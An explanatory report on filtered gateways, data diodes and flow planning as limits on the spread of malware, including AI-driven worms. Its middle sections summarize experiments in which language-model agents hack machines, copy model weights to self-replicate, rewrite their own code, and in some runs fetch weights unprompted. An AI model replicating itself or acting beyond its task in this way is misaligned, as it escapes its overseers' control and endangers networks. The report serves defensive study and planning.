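# Low-bandwidth, filtered gateways between networks as a limit on the spread of malware

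## Networks, malware and the devices that stand between them

A filtered gateway joins two computer networks but passes only certain kinds of data between them, often in one direction and at a capped rate. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use such gateways to feed data into classified networks. Nuclear plants and some factories use them to send out readings from their control systems while keeping outside traffic away from the machinery.

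The same devices affect the spread of malware, which is software that harms or hijacks the machines it runs on. Malware has to cross the links between networks to spread from one to another, and it has few ways to cross a narrow link that carries only a few kinds of data. But restricting a link also hinders the ordinary work that relies on it. The practical question is how long a gateway can delay spreading programs, including AI-driven ones that adapt as they go, before the harm from lost traffic outweighs the benefit of the delay.

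### How networks exchange data, and how malware uses the exchange

Computers send data over a network in packets, short blocks that each carry a piece of the message and the addresses of the sender and receiver. Most programs open a connection before they send data. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) describes the usual steps. Once the two machines have established the connection, the sender transmits a message and keeps a copy. If an acknowledgement comes back, the sender discards the copy. If the receiver reports an error, or no answer arrives in time, the sender transmits the message again. When nothing is left to send, the two machines close the connection.

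TCP, the internet's main protocol for connections, needs traffic in both directions even when a file is only going from one office to another, because the receiver acknowledges the data it gets. UDP, a simpler protocol, has no acknowledgements, so a sender that relies on UDP alone never learns whether its packets arrived.

Malware can use a network connection to get into a machine, receive commands and send data out. To get in, it needs a program on the receiving machine to accept and mishandle hostile data, such as a document that a person opens or packets that exploit a flaw in the software that reads them. Story and den Besten (2026) point out in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* that the most advanced attacks need no action by the user and work on fully updated machines. Such attacks rely on zero-days, flaws that the software's makers have not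 yet patched.

Once running, malware commonly opens an outbound connection to a machine the attacker controls. It receives commands or more code over this connection and sends stolen data back the same way. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), a government guide to high-security gateways, lists among the main threats to a protected network an attacker sending in malicious software to leak data back out.

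Some kinds of malware depend on the connection more than others. Spyware is useless if it can't send out the data it collects. A worm, which copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help, may not need the connection after it gets in if it is designed only to damage the machines it reaches.

### What each device enforces

The simplest defence is an air gap, the absence of any network link between two systems. In practice, data still crosses the gap because people need to move it. For instance, they bring software updates to the isolated system on a USB drive. The Australian Cyber Security Centre treats such a drive as a temporary connection that often lacks the checks a permanent gateway would apply.

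A gateway between two linked networks is any device or system through which all traffic between them must pass. The most common type is the firewall, which compares packets with a list of rules. These rules typically specify which machines may exchange data, which services they may use, and which side may open the connection. A data diode is a link whose hardware can carry data in only one direction.

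A content filter works on what the packets carry. It checks each whole item, such as a message or a file, against a description of what should pass, or takes the item apart and builds a clean copy. The safest filters pass only what is on an allow-list. Filtering is usually combined with a protocol break, in which the gateway ends the connection from the sending machine, extracts the content and sends it over a new connection on the far side. The original packets, and anything an attacker hid in their structure, go no further.

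A guard communicates with each network separately and passes between them only content that clears its filter. A rate limit caps how much data, or how many messages or connections, may cross in a given time.

"Cross-domain solution" is the official name for a high-assurance gateway between networks of different trust. A typical one-way version has a diode in the middle and, on each side, computers that process and filter the data. A two-way version commonly has a separate diode and filters for each direction. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, says in its *Information Security Manual* that this separation makes it much harder for an attacker to use a single path both to launch an attack and to take information out. The Australian Cyber Security Centre contrasts cross-domain solutions with ordinary commercial gateways, which are generally single devices that permit many network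 services and have no protocol break.

| Device | What it enforces | What the enforcement rests on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air gap | No network traffic at all | Physics, though people can still carry data across |
| Firewall | Which connections may exist | Software |
| Data diode | The direction of flow | Physics |
| Content filter | The form and content of each item | Software |
| Guard | Which content crosses, after a protocol break | Software, often on a hardened operating system |
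| Rate limit | How much crosses in a given time | Usually software; a slow physical link also sets a ceiling |
| Cross-domain solution | A complete policy for one pair of networks | Software, usually with diodes for direction |

Only the air gap and the diode get their main guarantee from physics, and neither inspects content. Any check of whether an item is harmless depends on software, which can itself have flaws.

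### Why a firewall is not a diode

Administrators can set a firewall to allow connections in one direction only, but the direction normally refers to which side may open a connection. Once a connection is open, packets flow both ways. For example, when an office worker's browser opens a connection to a website, the page that comes back may be malicious.

A firewall with rules against every inward packet would still be less secure than a diode, because its rules are in software, and Story and den Besten note that an attacker who finds a flaw in that software could change them. A diode has no such rules to change. An optical diode has a light source on the sending side and a detector on the receiving side, with no light path back. *One-way network link keeps systems secure*, from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, quotes Curt Nilsen, who developed one there, as saying that data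 could go the other way only if the detector began to emit light.

This difference matters more as zero-days become easier to find. Attackers have tended to save them for valuable targets, because they were scarce and lose their value once the software's maker patches the flaw. Story and den Besten expect AI to speed up the discovery of zero-days and so expose more organisations to attacks that use them.

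A diode controls only the direction of flow, so malware inside a file sent in the permitted direction crosses with it. Whoever installs the diode chooses that direction according to what needs protecting.

### Two rules for one-way links

The reasoning behind that choice comes from two models developed in the 1970s at MITRE, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. Their inventors designed them for a single computer with many users and many levels of classification, but the same logic applies to networks.

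Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, set out to protect secrets and defined a security compromise as unauthorized access to information. In the developed form of their model, each running program and each store of data has a security level. A program may read only from stores at or below its own level and write only to stores at or above it. Lecturers at Portland State University (2008) teach these rules as "no read up" and "no write down".

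The second half exists because programs cannot be trusted to judge what to write where, as a person with clearance for secrets presumably can. According to Multicians, a site on the history of the Multics operating system, the rule was meant to stop Trojan horses, programs with a hidden harmful function, from sending data to lower levels. With both halves in force, information can move only upward, regardless of what any program is written to do.

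For a network, this means that secrets stay in if nothing can leave. A defence ministry might bring public weather forecasts into its secret network through a diode that points inward. If one forecast file contained a Trojan horse, the program could run and find the ministry's war plans, but it could not send them out through the gateway. It could still delete them, which the Bell–LaPadula rule does not prevent.

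*Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (Biba, 1977) addresses damage to data, using the example of a database of interstate transport routes. The database is not secret, and many unimportant programs use it, but the military's logistics programs would depend on it in a national emergency. Anyone should therefore be able to read it, but almost no one should be able to change it, and a secrecy level cannot express that combination.

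Biba therefore gave programs and data a second label, an integrity level, which reflects how much harm their corruption could do and how much they can be trusted. His strict integrity policy reverses the secrecy rule, so a program may read only data at or above its own integrity level and write only to stores at or below that level.

To prove that this works, suppose information travels along a chain of programs, each reading from one store and writing to the next. The reading rule puts each program's integrity level at or below that of the store it reads, and the writing rule puts the next store's level at or below the program's. The level therefore never rises along the chain, so information from a low-integrity source can never reach a higher-integrity store, however many steps it takes. Biba also counted running a program as reading, because a machine must read a program's instructions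 to carry them out. Under that definition, a trusted system cannot run code from an untrusted source, including the code a worm has to deliver.

A trusted system stays sound if nothing untrusted can enter it. Story and den Besten illustrate their software with a factory whose sensors publish readings to a server on the industrial network. A diode pointing outward copies the readings to the office network. An attacker who controls every computer in the office still cannot send a packet through that link to the factory floor. The attacker can read the sensor data, a risk the factory's operators have presumably accepted.

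Both guarantees cover only the routes that the rules govern, so a USB drive or a forgotten modem defeats them. Biba added that his policy holds only to the extent that people assign the levels correctly, and that it works by denying programs access to a good deal of data.

The two rules also restrict traffic in opposite directions. A network that holds secrets and controls machinery is subject to both, and if the outside network is neither secret nor trusted, only an air gap strictly satisfies them. A one-way gateway breaks one rule by design and a two-way gateway breaks both, so filters and rate limits are used to make the violation tolerable.

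### From military networks to industry

Engineers developed the first guards in the late 1970s, before diodes and roughly a decade before firewalls, to remove sensitive information from data leaving classified systems. The diode had its name by the time Cohen (1988) published *Designing provably correct information networks with digital diodes* in *Computers & Security*. Nilsen's optical version at Sandia grew out of arms control work, for which he wanted to make unclassified monitoring data available to people on both classified and unclassified systems. Owl Computing Technologies obtained rights to the technology in 1998 and later offered products to defence companies, government agencies, heavy industry and health care. Diodes also spread to nuclear power plants, and the US nuclear regulator's documents mention them often. Adoption has been slower outside these fields, which Story and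 den Besten attribute partly to price, since some commercial models cost more than a hundred thousand dollars.

### The design problem

*Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One-Way Communication Systems*, a 1997 talk by Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues, begins with the simplest way to prevent leaks between two networks, which is to separate them physically. Separation blocks all unauthorized data, but it also blocks data that people on the protected side want.

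Any data at all brings complications, as acknowledgements show. Kang and Moskowitz explain that a link into a secret network is unreliable without acknowledgements, because the sender cannot tell what went missing, but can be insecure with them. If malware is running on both sides, the copy inside can leak secrets by sending some acknowledgements promptly and others late, which the copy outside reads as 0s and 1s. A path like this, which passes information through a link in a way its designers never intended, is called a covert channel.

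An office document has many more places to hide data than a temperature reading does. The Australian Cyber Security Centre considers the ways of hiding data inside valid data effectively unlimited, and concludes that a gateway handling complex data types can only reduce the capacity of covert channels. It also warns that more complex data carries a higher risk of importing malware, so it advises owners to restrict the data types they allow.

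An owner who wants more connection than an air gap allows therefore cannot be certain of keeping malware out. The design must preserve the traffic the two networks need, in the simplest form that works, while stopping hostile traffic or at least slowing it.

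## What a spreading program has to send across a boundary

A program that spreads from one network to another may have to get three things through the gateway: the code that gains entry to a machine on the other side, the program that will run there, and the traffic that program needs afterwards. These range from a few hundred bytes to terabytes, so a limit that stops one may have no effect on another.

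### Entry code, payload and later traffic

Entry code, the hostile data that triggers a flaw in the software reading it, can be very small and only has to cross once, so a rate limit does little against it. The main obstacle is the content filter, because entry code has to be inside an item that the filter accepts and survive any rebuilding of that item.

The payload is the data that must cross before the spreading program can run on the other side. In the simplest worms, the payload and the entry code are the same thing. The Slammer worm of 2003 was 376 bytes long and fit in one UDP packet, so it needed no reply from the machine it attacked. With larger malware, a small loader often gets in first and then fetches the rest. A diode that points inward blocks the loader's request. An attacker outside could still send the remaining pieces without a request, but would have to get every piece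 past the filter without learning which ones had arrived.

Later traffic includes commands from the attacker, updates to the program, outgoing stolen data, and information that copies share, such as passwords. Each message may be tiny, but messages recur for as long as the program runs, and many need a reply, so a one-way link badly disrupts this traffic.

An AI-driven program has more to send because its decisions come from a large language model, an AI system that produces text and computer code. The model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, usually account for nearly all of the program's size. The program also needs a harness, ordinary software that gives the model instructions, keeps a record of earlier steps and runs the commands the model writes. The harness usually has to cross the boundary, but the weights have to cross only if the new copy has no other model to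 use. It might find one already installed on the far side, or send its queries back through the gateway to a model outside.

### How big the payload is

The size of a weights file depends on how many parameters the model has, meaning the individual numbers in the file, and on how many bits store each one:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish models at 16 bits per parameter. Users often compress them to 4 bits, which loses some accuracy but cuts the file to a quarter of its size. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026), a test of small models in a home-automation system, used 4-bit models with 0.8 billion to 26 billion parameters. The formula gives file sizes of 0.4 to 13 gigabytes for these models. Real files are somewhat larger because they usually store some parts of the model at more than 4 bits per parameter.

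Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used a larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it. Its 122 billion parameters came to about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one byte each.

The companies behind the most capable models rarely publish parameter counts, so the sizes of those models can only be estimated. A model with a trillion parameters would take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 500 gigabytes at 4. Its weights would normally be stored on the company's own servers, and a worm could carry them only after someone had stolen them.

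A program that uses a model running elsewhere is far smaller than one that carries its own. The developer of a harness for finding software bugs wrote on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, that everything except the model takes up less than 4 megabytes. This is one person's figure, but it is plausible for a compact program. An agent may need to send even less if the harness is already on the other side of the boundary. According to the essay *personality self replicators*, a small set of text files defines an agent built on the open-source framework OpenClaw, and the agent could reproduce by copying those files alone. Such an agent depends more on outside resources, since the copy still needs a machine that runs the framework and a model that answers its queries.

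For comparison, NotPetya, a highly destructive conventional worm from 2017, was a few hundred kilobytes in size, according to *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025).

| What crosses | Example | Approximate size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A complete early worm | Slammer | 376 bytes |
| Instructions, or a description of a flaw | A few pages of text | Several kilobytes |
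| A complete later worm | NotPetya | A few hundred kilobytes |
| Agent software without a model | A bug-finding harness | Under 4 megabytes |
| A small open-weight model | 0.8 to 4 billion parameters at 4 bits | 0.4 to 2 gigabytes |
| A medium open-weight model | 26 billion parameters at 4 bits | 13 gigabytes |
| A large open-weight model | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 119 gigabytes |
| A frontier model | One trillion parameters (assumed) | 0.5 to 2 terabytes |

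The largest entry is about five billion times the size of the smallest. Two experiments from 2026 give some idea of where AI-driven worms fall in this range.

### A worm that devises its own attacks

A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they exploit stops it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an open-weight model could drive a worm that works out a separate attack for each machine.

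The researchers built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices, some running Linux and some Windows. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, such as a well-known software flaw or a default password. In each of 15 runs, the researchers released the worm from a single machine and left it alone for seven days.

On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and started a working copy of itself on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chains reached seven generations of copies. Only 44% of attempts to take control succeeded, and most failures came from errors in the attack code that the model wrote. The worm spread anyway because other copies tried the same machines again.

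Reaching half the network took about five days, which is slow for a worm. Guan and colleagues attribute this to the hundreds of model queries that each target required, and they expect the time to shrink as models and hardware improve.

Where the model ran matters a great deal for a gateway. The model was open-weight, published in 2025, and small enough to run on a single GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models) with 80 gigabytes of memory. The worm is designed to install its own copy of the model whenever it captures a machine with a suitable GPU. Copies of the worm on weaker machines then send their queries to that machine. But the team had too few GPUs to equip 15 simulated networks, so in the main runs a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the networks answered every query. Queries travelled back through the chain of infected machines to the starting point, and the answers returned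 the same way.

So the worm never had to move a model's weights in those runs. The 62% figure is for a program that had a fairly small payload and constantly exchanged data with a model running elsewhere.

Suppose each query and its answer total roughly 20,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, at about four bytes each. At 300 queries per target, the worm would exchange 24 megabytes for each machine it attacked. It would have to attack more than 500 machines before this traffic equaled the size of one 4-bit copy of a 27-billion-parameter model. Querying a model across the boundary therefore takes relatively little traffic, but it requires a link that works in both directions. A diode pointing either way would block the exchange, and a copy of the worm already inside could continue only with a model on its own side.

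The team tested local installation separately on the five machines meant to have GPUs, and gave the worm administrator access at the start. The worm got a model running and launched a copy that used it in 68.8% of 32 attempts. Launching a copy that relied on the shared pool succeeded in 93.8% of attempts. Guan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the extra engineering needed to install a model server, and think a more mature harness would close much of it.

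The test network was much easier for the worm than a real one. Every machine had a weakness and could reach all the others, and none ran antivirus or other active defences. Guan and colleagues call this a worst case. They also left out features that would have helped the worm hide. The shared pool may have made the spread look faster than it would be for an attacker starting with one GPU. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the experiment is stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden, and dividing a network still breaks the paths it spreads along.

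### Programs that carry their own model

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the case that the main Toronto runs left out. In the study by Air and colleagues, an agent on one machine had to break into a second machine through a flaw in a web application, get login details, and copy across a model's weights, the harness and the software that runs the model. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered queries.

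The open-weight models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead.

| Model in control | Weights it copied | Runs with a working copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |
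| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) |

These counts exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Some models refused often. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so its success rate over all runs was 7%. That low rate offers little reassurance, because anyone who has an open model's weights can train the refusals away.

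The rate rose from 6% to 81% in the nine months between the releases of Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Stronger models have come out since, so current ones can probably do at least as well as the rates in the table.

Copies could also make further copies. In the most realistic test, Qwen3.6-27B started from one prompt on a machine in Canada and, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn, breaking into each through a different flaw. With the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate fell to 9% at the second step of a chain of copies and 6% at the third.

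Each full copy of that larger model required transferring about 119 gigabytes, and a replication took 30 to 60 minutes. In most successful runs, the data came directly from the attacking machine. In some, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for AI models, although nobody had suggested this. If a protected network has another route to the internet, the largest part of the payload may never pass through the gateway.

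### Whether anyone would notice 100 gigabytes

Some security specialists thought the Palisade results looked worse than they were. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security expert, told the Guardian that the test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He expected a far less frightening outcome on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring.

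Air and colleagues concede much of this. Each target had one easy flaw and no intrusion detection, and stored login details where a real web application rarely would. The prompt also named the target. These are good reasons to doubt that the success rates would carry over to a defended network, but they concern how hard it is to get in, not how much data has to move afterwards.

A sceptic could also argue that transferring around 100 gigabytes to every captured machine should be easy to notice. Dubber and Lazar answer that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large organisations without being detected in time, as in the breach of the health insurer Anthem. Air and colleagues add that large model transfers are routine wherever people work with AI.

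Those replies are convincing for ordinary networks, where large transfers are routine, but much weaker for a narrow gateway. On a link that normally carries a few megabytes of sensor readings, 119 gigabytes would stand out immediately. Even if nobody was watching, a rate limit of 10 megabits per second would make the transfer take about 26 hours.

However, this protection depends on the payload staying large. In the Palisade tests, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded more often than the model with 122 billion parameters. By the formula above, the smaller model's weights would take 54 gigabytes at 16 bits and 13.5 at 4 bits. Air and colleagues do not report how well a 4-bit version would perform.

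It is unclear how much smaller a capable model could be. For *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models to write the code that would let them replicate. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two open-weight models with 27 billion and 31 billion parameters. The researchers also ran eighteen models of up to 30 billion parameters locally, in 4-bit form, and none of those succeeded.

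The minimum may be lower than the 13 gigabytes or so that this suggests, since a worm's author can write the replication code in advance. Guan and colleagues did so because their model kept making errors when it tried to install copies unaided. With ready-made tools, it installed copies on 88% of the machines it had taken over.

Smaller models may also be catching up. *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns* (Kovacs, October 2026) reports experiments by the AI company Anthropic in which cheap TV boxes ran capable models. Anthropic's researchers also found that small models could set up model servers on different kinds of hardware, according to *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Power Self-Spreading AI Worms* (Ahmed, 2026). Spread from one such device to the next is still a forecast, but if it happens, the payload could drop to a gigabyte or two.

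Even a large model has to cross a gateway only once, because later copies can take the weights from the first copy over the internal network, where no gateway slows them. The gateway therefore has to pass 100 gigabytes for the whole network, rather than 100 gigabytes for every machine, as the sceptic's objection assumes.

A worm doesn't have to send model weights across the gateway if a model is already behind it. An organisation that runs an open-weight model to control a building, for example, already holds most of the data a worm would need, so the worm only has to send a harness of a few megabytes or less. An owner who relies on the size of model weights for protection therefore has to know which machines behind the gateway hold a model, and which could run one.

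Hardware also limits where a program can spread. Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, pointed out that a replicating agent could not use just any computer, since larger language models need particular GPUs. Rohlf also thought autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, because secure infrastructure would constrain agents and no model of the time could exploit software well enough. The 2026 experiments have made the point about exploiting software out of date, but the need for hardware remains. Air and colleagues suspect that finding reachable, vulnerable servers with GPUs is the main bottleneck for a program like theirs. If a water works' control network has no such machine, a large model could not run there, which would be an obstacle at least until small models on weak devices become good enough.

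### Improvements that need a large transfer and improvements that don't

A self-improving program can, for example, find new ways into machines as it spreads. Some improvements take as much bandwidth as the original payload. If the program's developers switch to a better model, the copies in every isolated network need the new weights, which are gigabytes for a small model and possibly terabytes for a frontier one. A tight rate limit can delay that kind of upgrade for a long time.

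The program could send improvements to its model without sending the whole model again. Developers often store the results of additional training as an adapter, a separate file of adjustments to the original weights that typically takes up tens or hundreds of megabytes.

Sending information about a new flaw takes almost no bandwidth. Guan and colleagues included three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the worm's model had finished training. The worm could look up published information about the flaws, and it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the flaws, it needed only a single document with publicly available instructions, and it succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts. Such a document might be a few kilobytes long.

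Better instructions are nearly as small, and they can matter as much as a better model. Guan and colleagues argue that earlier tests underrated small models because the models lacked information when they needed it, and that a good harness can supply it. A revised harness is at most a few megabytes, and a revised prompt is a page or two of text. The copies in their experiment also shared every password they found, so one copy could log in with a password another had just discovered. Such a message takes a few dozen bytes.

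A worm can make some improvements to itself without transferring any data. The researchers had not told the worm to improve itself, but several times it rewrote its own code after a failed attempt. They also cite an experiment in which eight GPU-hours spent on techniques such as refining prompts and self-training raised a 32-billion-parameter model's performance at hacking tasks by more than 40%. A copy with a suitable GPU could do similar work behind a gateway that let nothing through.

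A rate limit can therefore delay new weights without delaying most other improvements. Content filtering cannot easily keep out knowledge of new flaws, because defenders need much of the same information. A protected network may import security bulletins so that its staff know what to patch, and a worm already inside could read them too. Bulletins usually give less detail than the document in the Toronto experiment. Still, a gateway that lets the bulletins in promptly but holds back the patches would give the worm a head start.

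## Deciding what may cross, and in which direction

A few kilobytes can be enough to improve a worm, so an owner cannot assume that hostile traffic will be too large to cross the gateway. The designer first has to decide which data flows should exist and which way each should run.

In January 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from six other countries published guidance for owners of operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as power grids and water works. The guidance, *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, advises owners to write a business case for each connection before designing it, to start connections only from inside the protected network, and to keep them open only while someone needs them. The agencies present its eight principles as goals rather than minimum requirements.

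### Listing the flows

The agencies' advice can be put in the form of a procedure:

1. List every flow of data between the two networks.
2. For each flow, record its purpose, direction, format, volume and longest tolerable delay, and what would happen if it stopped.
3. Name a senior person who answers for the risk.
4. Refuse the flow if there is another acceptable way to achieve its purpose.
5. Otherwise, make it one-way if the sender can manage without a reply.
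6. Allow it both ways, under guard, only if a one-way link cannot do the job.
7. Refuse everything that is not on the list, and review the list regularly.

Step 1 can be hard in an old plant, where engineers may have added connections for decades without updating the drawings. The NCSC's *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, an earlier guide from the same group of agencies, recommends combining documents, device settings and staff knowledge with passive monitoring, which records traffic without adding any. Active scanning sends probes to each device and can crash older ones. The drawings may also omit some flows, such as those through a 4G modem that a supplier built into its equipment. The finished list needs protection because it would help an attacker plan a route in.

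The details in step 2 determine how strict the gateway can be. There is time for slow checks and human review if a flow can wait a day, but not if it needs an answer within a second.

The business case for a connection should state why it is necessary, what benefit it brings, what new dependencies it creates, how much risk is acceptable, what a compromise could do and who is accountable. Dependencies are easy to miss. For example, a factory that starts taking orders directly from an office computer may have to stop production when that computer fails.

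Step 7 matches a rule in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for gateways* (2025) that gateways should allow only explicitly authorised flows.

If connections can only be started from inside the protected network, an attacker who scans the boundary finds nothing to connect to. But this rule, like a firewall's rules, doesn't make traffic one-way. It also doesn't stop malware already inside from connecting to outside machines, so the gateway needs an allow-list of destinations as well.

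### An electricity operator's four flows

Consider a fictional electricity operator that runs 20 generating units from one control network. It sends out measurements at 200 kilobits per second (kbit/s). It brings in 5 gigabytes of software updates a week and a few kilobytes of generating schedules a day. A supplier also wants remote access to repair the control equipment. The operator's managers reach these decisions:

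| Flow | Volume | Tolerable delay | Who answers for it | Decision | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measurements to the office and the grid's dispatcher | 200 kbit/s, all day | A few seconds | Head of operations | One-way, outward | Readers need the data but have no need to send anything back |
| Software updates | 5 GB a week | Several days | Head of engineering | One-way, inward, after checks | Machines need the fixes, but not a live link to the software's makers |
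| Generating schedules from the dispatcher | About 4 KB a day | An hour or two | Control room manager | One-way, inward, in one fixed format | A short table of numbers is easy to check |
| Supplier's remote access | Varies | About a second per command | Head of maintenance | Refuse permanent access; allow guarded two-way sessions on request | Exported data is enough for most diagnosis, but some repairs need a live session |

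The measurements add up to about 15 gigabytes a week, three times as much as the updates. They are still the safest of the four flows for the machinery, because a diode pointing outward lets nothing in. The main risk is that an attacker can learn something about the plant from them, so the NCSC's architecture guide advises owners to remove sensitive material before data leaves. It also recommends one export route for all readers, since each extra route must also be configured correctly.

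The updates carry the most risk because they are programs that the control machines will run. Biba's integrity rule would forbid them unless the operator trusted their source as much as its own systems. The limit of 5 gigabytes a week also leaves plenty of room for an attacker who can get past the checks. A small AI model would fit in one week's allowance, and a 13-gigabyte model would take less than three weeks to send.

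The NCSC warns that owners who choose not to update leave their devices in a known vulnerable state. A worm that got in by another route could easily infect those devices. The operator therefore allows updates but removes the live link to the maker's server that a machine would normally use to find and download them. Instead, staff outside the control network collect the updates for the machines on their list and submit them to the gateway for checking.

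The schedules set the output of each generating unit for every half-hour of the next day. With 20 units, 48 half-hours and four digits per value, that comes to 3,840 digits. An attack as small as the Slammer worm would fit in that space, but a filter that accepts only digits in the expected positions would block it. A false schedule could still do damage without malware, for instance by setting every unit to stop at once. The operator therefore has the filter check that the values are plausible, and an engineer reviews the schedule before anyone acts on it.

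Schedules and updates travel in the same direction but tolerate very different delays. At 10 megabits per second, 5 gigabytes of updates would occupy a link for a little over an hour, which is much of the time a schedule can wait. The operator should therefore give schedules priority or their own link.

### Queries that need answers

An analyst in the operator's office may want to know how the voltage at one substation varied last winter. On an ordinary network, the analyst's program would query the historian, a database on the control network that stores past measurements. That query would flow into the control network, even though the analyst only wants to read data.

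The NCSC recommends copying the historian's data over a one-way link to a second database in a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a buffer network between the protected network and the outside. The analyst queries the copy, so the query never reaches the control network.

*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, by CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) and the Australian Signals Directorate, recommends pushing data out to AI tools so that the tools need no lasting access to the control network. An AI system that predicts when a generator will fail, for example, could run entirely on exported measurements.

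However, a copy holds only the data the operator chose to export, and it may have gaps where packets were lost. It also cannot support a service that has to control the plant, such as an office program that adjusts generators as electricity prices change. The NCSC advises that business and analysis systems should be able to observe the equipment but not control it, so the operator would block the program's commands. An engineer in the control room could still read the program's advice and decide whether to follow it.

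### Remote repair

Repair is harder to make one-way, because an engineer sends a command, looks at the result and then chooses the next command.

The NCSC's architecture guide puts suppliers in its lowest trust level, because a system's owner has little control over their security, and advises against letting a less trusted system administer a more trusted one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre calls such access "browse-up" and warns that an untrusted device could inject commands into the protected system. The Centre rules out browse-up from untrusted devices for classified systems.

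The operator can avoid many remote sessions by exporting measurements and logs to the supplier, who then advises the operator's own engineers by phone. This is slower and needs competent staff on site, but all commands come from inside the network.

For faults that those engineers cannot fix, the NCSC recommends a broker, an intermediary computer in the DMZ. In the operator's version:

1. An employee opens a connection from the control network to the broker.
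2. The supplier's engineer signs in to the broker from outside, using more than a password.
3. The broker relays the session to the one machine that needs repair and records what happens.
4. The employee watches the session and closes the connection when the work is done.

All suppliers can share one broker, which leaves fewer ways in than giving each supplier a separate connection. The broker's security is critical, because during a session only software separates the control network from the outside.

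Opening the connection only when needed reduces the time available to an attacker. Four three-hour sessions a year would total 12 of 8,760 hours, or about 0.14%. That helps against someone who probes the boundary at random, but a program hiding on the supplier's laptop can wait for the next session. The operator therefore has to check the laptop or lend the supplier's engineer a machine that the operator controls.

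If the contract guarantees the supplier access around the clock, the operator cannot close the link between repairs. The NCSC advises owners to remove such terms where they can and, where they can't, to monitor the supplier's actions and allow it access only to the equipment it maintains.

### Flows whose loss is dangerous

A gateway that blocks too much can also cause harm. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises that a gateway should fail securely, blocking data when something goes wrong. This is usually right for an office document, but a blocked schedule could leave generators following an outdated plan. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns that isolating vital systems triggers manual processes and can interrupt exchanges with other utilities and dispatchers.

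It is better to prepare a fallback that doesn't depend on the link than to have the gateway let schedules through unchecked when the filter fails, because an attacker could exploit that by making the filter fail. The need for a fallback is why the procedure includes working out what would happen if each flow stopped. If no valid schedule has arrived by a set hour, for example, staff in the operator's control room could phone the dispatcher and enter the figures by hand. This would be tedious but workable, since there are only a few kilobytes of numbers to enter and an hour or two to spare.

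A phone call would not work for a flow that could tolerate only a few seconds' delay. If the dispatcher constantly sent small corrections to balance supply and demand, each generating unit would need a safe setting it could hold on its own when the corrections stopped. The operator might also need a second link, and the NCSC's architecture guide advises making a backup as secure as the main link. Otherwise an attacker could disrupt the main link to push traffic onto the weaker backup.

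The outgoing measurements are easier to protect. Because they leave through a diode, the operator can keep sending them when an emergency isolation plan cuts the other links, so the dispatcher can still see the state of the plant. Some regulators require infrastructure companies to supply data continuously to named third parties, and the NCSC suggests diodes or cross-domain solutions for those flows too.

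### Why import and export need separate paths

The operator now has two flows coming in and one going out, and could run all three through a single filtering computer. But an attacker who took over that computer with a malicious update could also use it to send data out and receive further commands.

When imports and outgoing measurements use separate paths, the computers that handle imports have no outward link. To send anything out, malware on one of them would have to get into the control network, reach the machine that sends the measurements and disguise its messages as readings. It could fail or be noticed at each step.

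The two directions also need different checks. Import filters mainly check for hostile content, while export filters check for data that should stay inside. Separate equipment for each direction lets the operator tighten one set of checks without weakening the other.

Rules for government networks require this separation. In New Zealand, the GCSB's *Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (2025) requires two-way gateways between classified networks and less classified ones to have a diode and physically separate equipment for each direction, and designated staff must authorise all exports. The Australian Signals Directorate requires isolated paths with independent security functions for gateways to secret networks. These rules may not apply to an electricity operator, but the same attack would work against it.

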